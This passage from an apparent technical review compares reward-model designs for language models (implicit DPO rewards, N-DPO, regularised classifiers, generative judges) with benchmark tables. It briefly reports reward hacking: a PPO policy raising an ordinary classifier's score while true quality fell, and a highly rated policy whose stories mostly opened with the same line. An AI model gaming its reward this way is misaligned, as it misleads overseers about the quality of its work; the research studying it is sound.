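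| OLMo-7B-SFT | DPO | 71.1 | 53.3 | 64.1 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | N-DPO | 73.3 | 54.6 | 64.3 |

(The table leaves out Mistral-7B because its published N-DPO figures appear to be in the wrong columns.)

N-DPO improved accuracy by 2.1 to 2.5 points on the training source. Out of distribution, it improved accuracy by 6.8 points in one of the four tests and changed it by about a point or less in the others. For Llama, the chosen learning rate was more than three times higher for N-DPO than for DPO, so the penalty may not explain the whole gain. The team didn't train a classifier on the same data, so it's unclear how much of the gap with a classifier N-DPO closes.

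Im and colleagues also found that a few tokens account for much of the fall in an answer's probability. After DPO on Llama, most token log-probabilities had changed by less than 2.5, but the largest drop within an answer was typically around 10. One unusual token could therefore outweigh many ordinary ones in the implicit reward, which is consistent with its sensitivity to exact wording.

### Regularising the classifier's hidden representations

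A classifier starts training with a random linear head on top of a language model that already has useful hidden representations. While the head is still poor, its gradients can distort those representations. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tried to prevent this by keeping the original output layer next to the new head and training both:

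$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

The first loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second trains the output layer to keep predicting text, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. The simplest text loss, which raises the probability of the chosen answers, gave the most stable results. The model uses only the new head for scoring, so it doesn't need a reference model. This head is nonlinear by default.

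Classifiers trained from Gemma-2B on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference pairs, were tested on held-out pairs and two other sets of human judgements: HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench, which contains chat questions.

| Training pairs | Classifier | Held-out pairs | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Ordinary | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
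| 400,000 | Three classifiers combined | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| 400,000 | Regularised | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Three classifiers combined | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| 40,000 | Regularised | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

Regularisation helped more out of distribution than in distribution, and more with the smaller training set. With 40,000 pairs, it raised accuracy by 8.4 points on HHH-Alignment and 3.9 on MT-Bench. Lin and colleagues found an average gap of 2.8 points between the two kinds of reward. The test sets differ, but how a classifier is trained can evidently matter as much as the choice between a classifier and an implicit reward.

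Freezing the language model and training only a new head was worse than ordinary training on every test. With 400,000 pairs, it reached just 63.8% on held-out pairs. So for general preferences, the classifier has to adapt the representations it inherits, even though they were good enough without adaptation in the Persona experiment.

The benefit also appeared in larger models. For Mistral-7B trained on 40,000 pairs, a regularised classifier with a linear head raised the RewardBench average from 68.2% to 78.3%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 classifier trained on one of the largest public preference datasets, regularisation raised it from 84.7% to 87.0%. Yang, Ding and colleagues also used the classifiers to train policies with PPO, and measured true quality by the score from a larger reward model. When they trained against the ordinary classifier, its score kept rising while the larger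 model's score fell. Both scores rose when they used the regularised classifier.

The same kind of text loss can badly damage an implicit reward. When Im and colleagues added a term to DPO that raises the probability of chosen answers, Llama's ranking accuracy fell from 74.7% to 37.7% on UltraFeedback and from 68.2% to 32.0% on HelpSteer2. This is probably because the text loss changes the token probabilities used to compute the implicit reward. In a classifier, the text loss affects the score only through the hidden representations.

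### Asking a model for a verdict

A generative reward model is a language model prompted to judge an answer, so it uses neither the linear head nor the log-ratio. One such model, Razin and colleagues' Yes/No judge, was nearly as robust to rewording as the classifier.

Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, showed the model both answers and asked which was better. They trained several versions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The simplest learned to output only the verdict. For the most successful, the model wrote its own reasoning before each verdict, and DPO then trained it to prefer reasoning that had led to the right choice. (This uses DPO to train a judge, not to obtain an implicit reward.)

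The verdict-only judge, the reasoning judge and the Bradley-Terry classifier all scored about 73% to 74% on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. On RewardBench, the verdict-only judge scored 78.9% and the reasoning judge 81.9%, both higher than the classifier. The reasoning judge's advantage was largest on safety, where it scored 91.0%.

Training on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, code and logic problems, produced a larger difference. The classifier was slightly more accurate than the reasoning judge on held-out pairs, at about 94% against 90.2%. But on RewardBench's unfamiliar reasoning pairs, the classifier did worse than chance, while the verdict-only judge scored 70.8% and the reasoning judge 87.2%. An untrained Llama judge prompted to reason before its verdict scored 76.6%, higher than the judge trained to give only a verdict.

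Mahan and colleagues used extra compute to get these scores, taking a majority vote over 32 samples for each comparison. In the UltraFeedback experiments, voting added 1.6 points on held-out pairs and 3.8 on RewardBench. The table shows what each approach needs to pick the best of 16 answers, assuming a knockout tournament for the pairwise judge.

| Reward model | Preparation | Work to pick the best of 16 |
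|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Train a separate model on comparisons | 16 passes through one model |
| Implicit reward | None if a DPO model and its reference already exist | 16 passes through each of two models |
| Yes/No judge | Prompt a model, or fine-tune it | 16 passes through one model |
| Pairwise judge with reasoning | Prompt a model, or train its reasoning | 15 comparisons, or 480 written verdicts with 32 votes each |

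Newer training methods can make a judge more accurate without voting. In 2026 experiments on stories, Raychev and colleagues compared ways of training a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The untrained judge agreed with their reference evaluator on 60.0% of pairs. Training it to copy a larger model's reasoning raised this to 64.7%, and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts raised it to 83.2%.

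Even so, policies trained with the verdict-only judges, which need less compute, were usually rated higher. But a high rating didn't mean that a policy's stories were varied. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained with the verdict-only judge opened with the same line.
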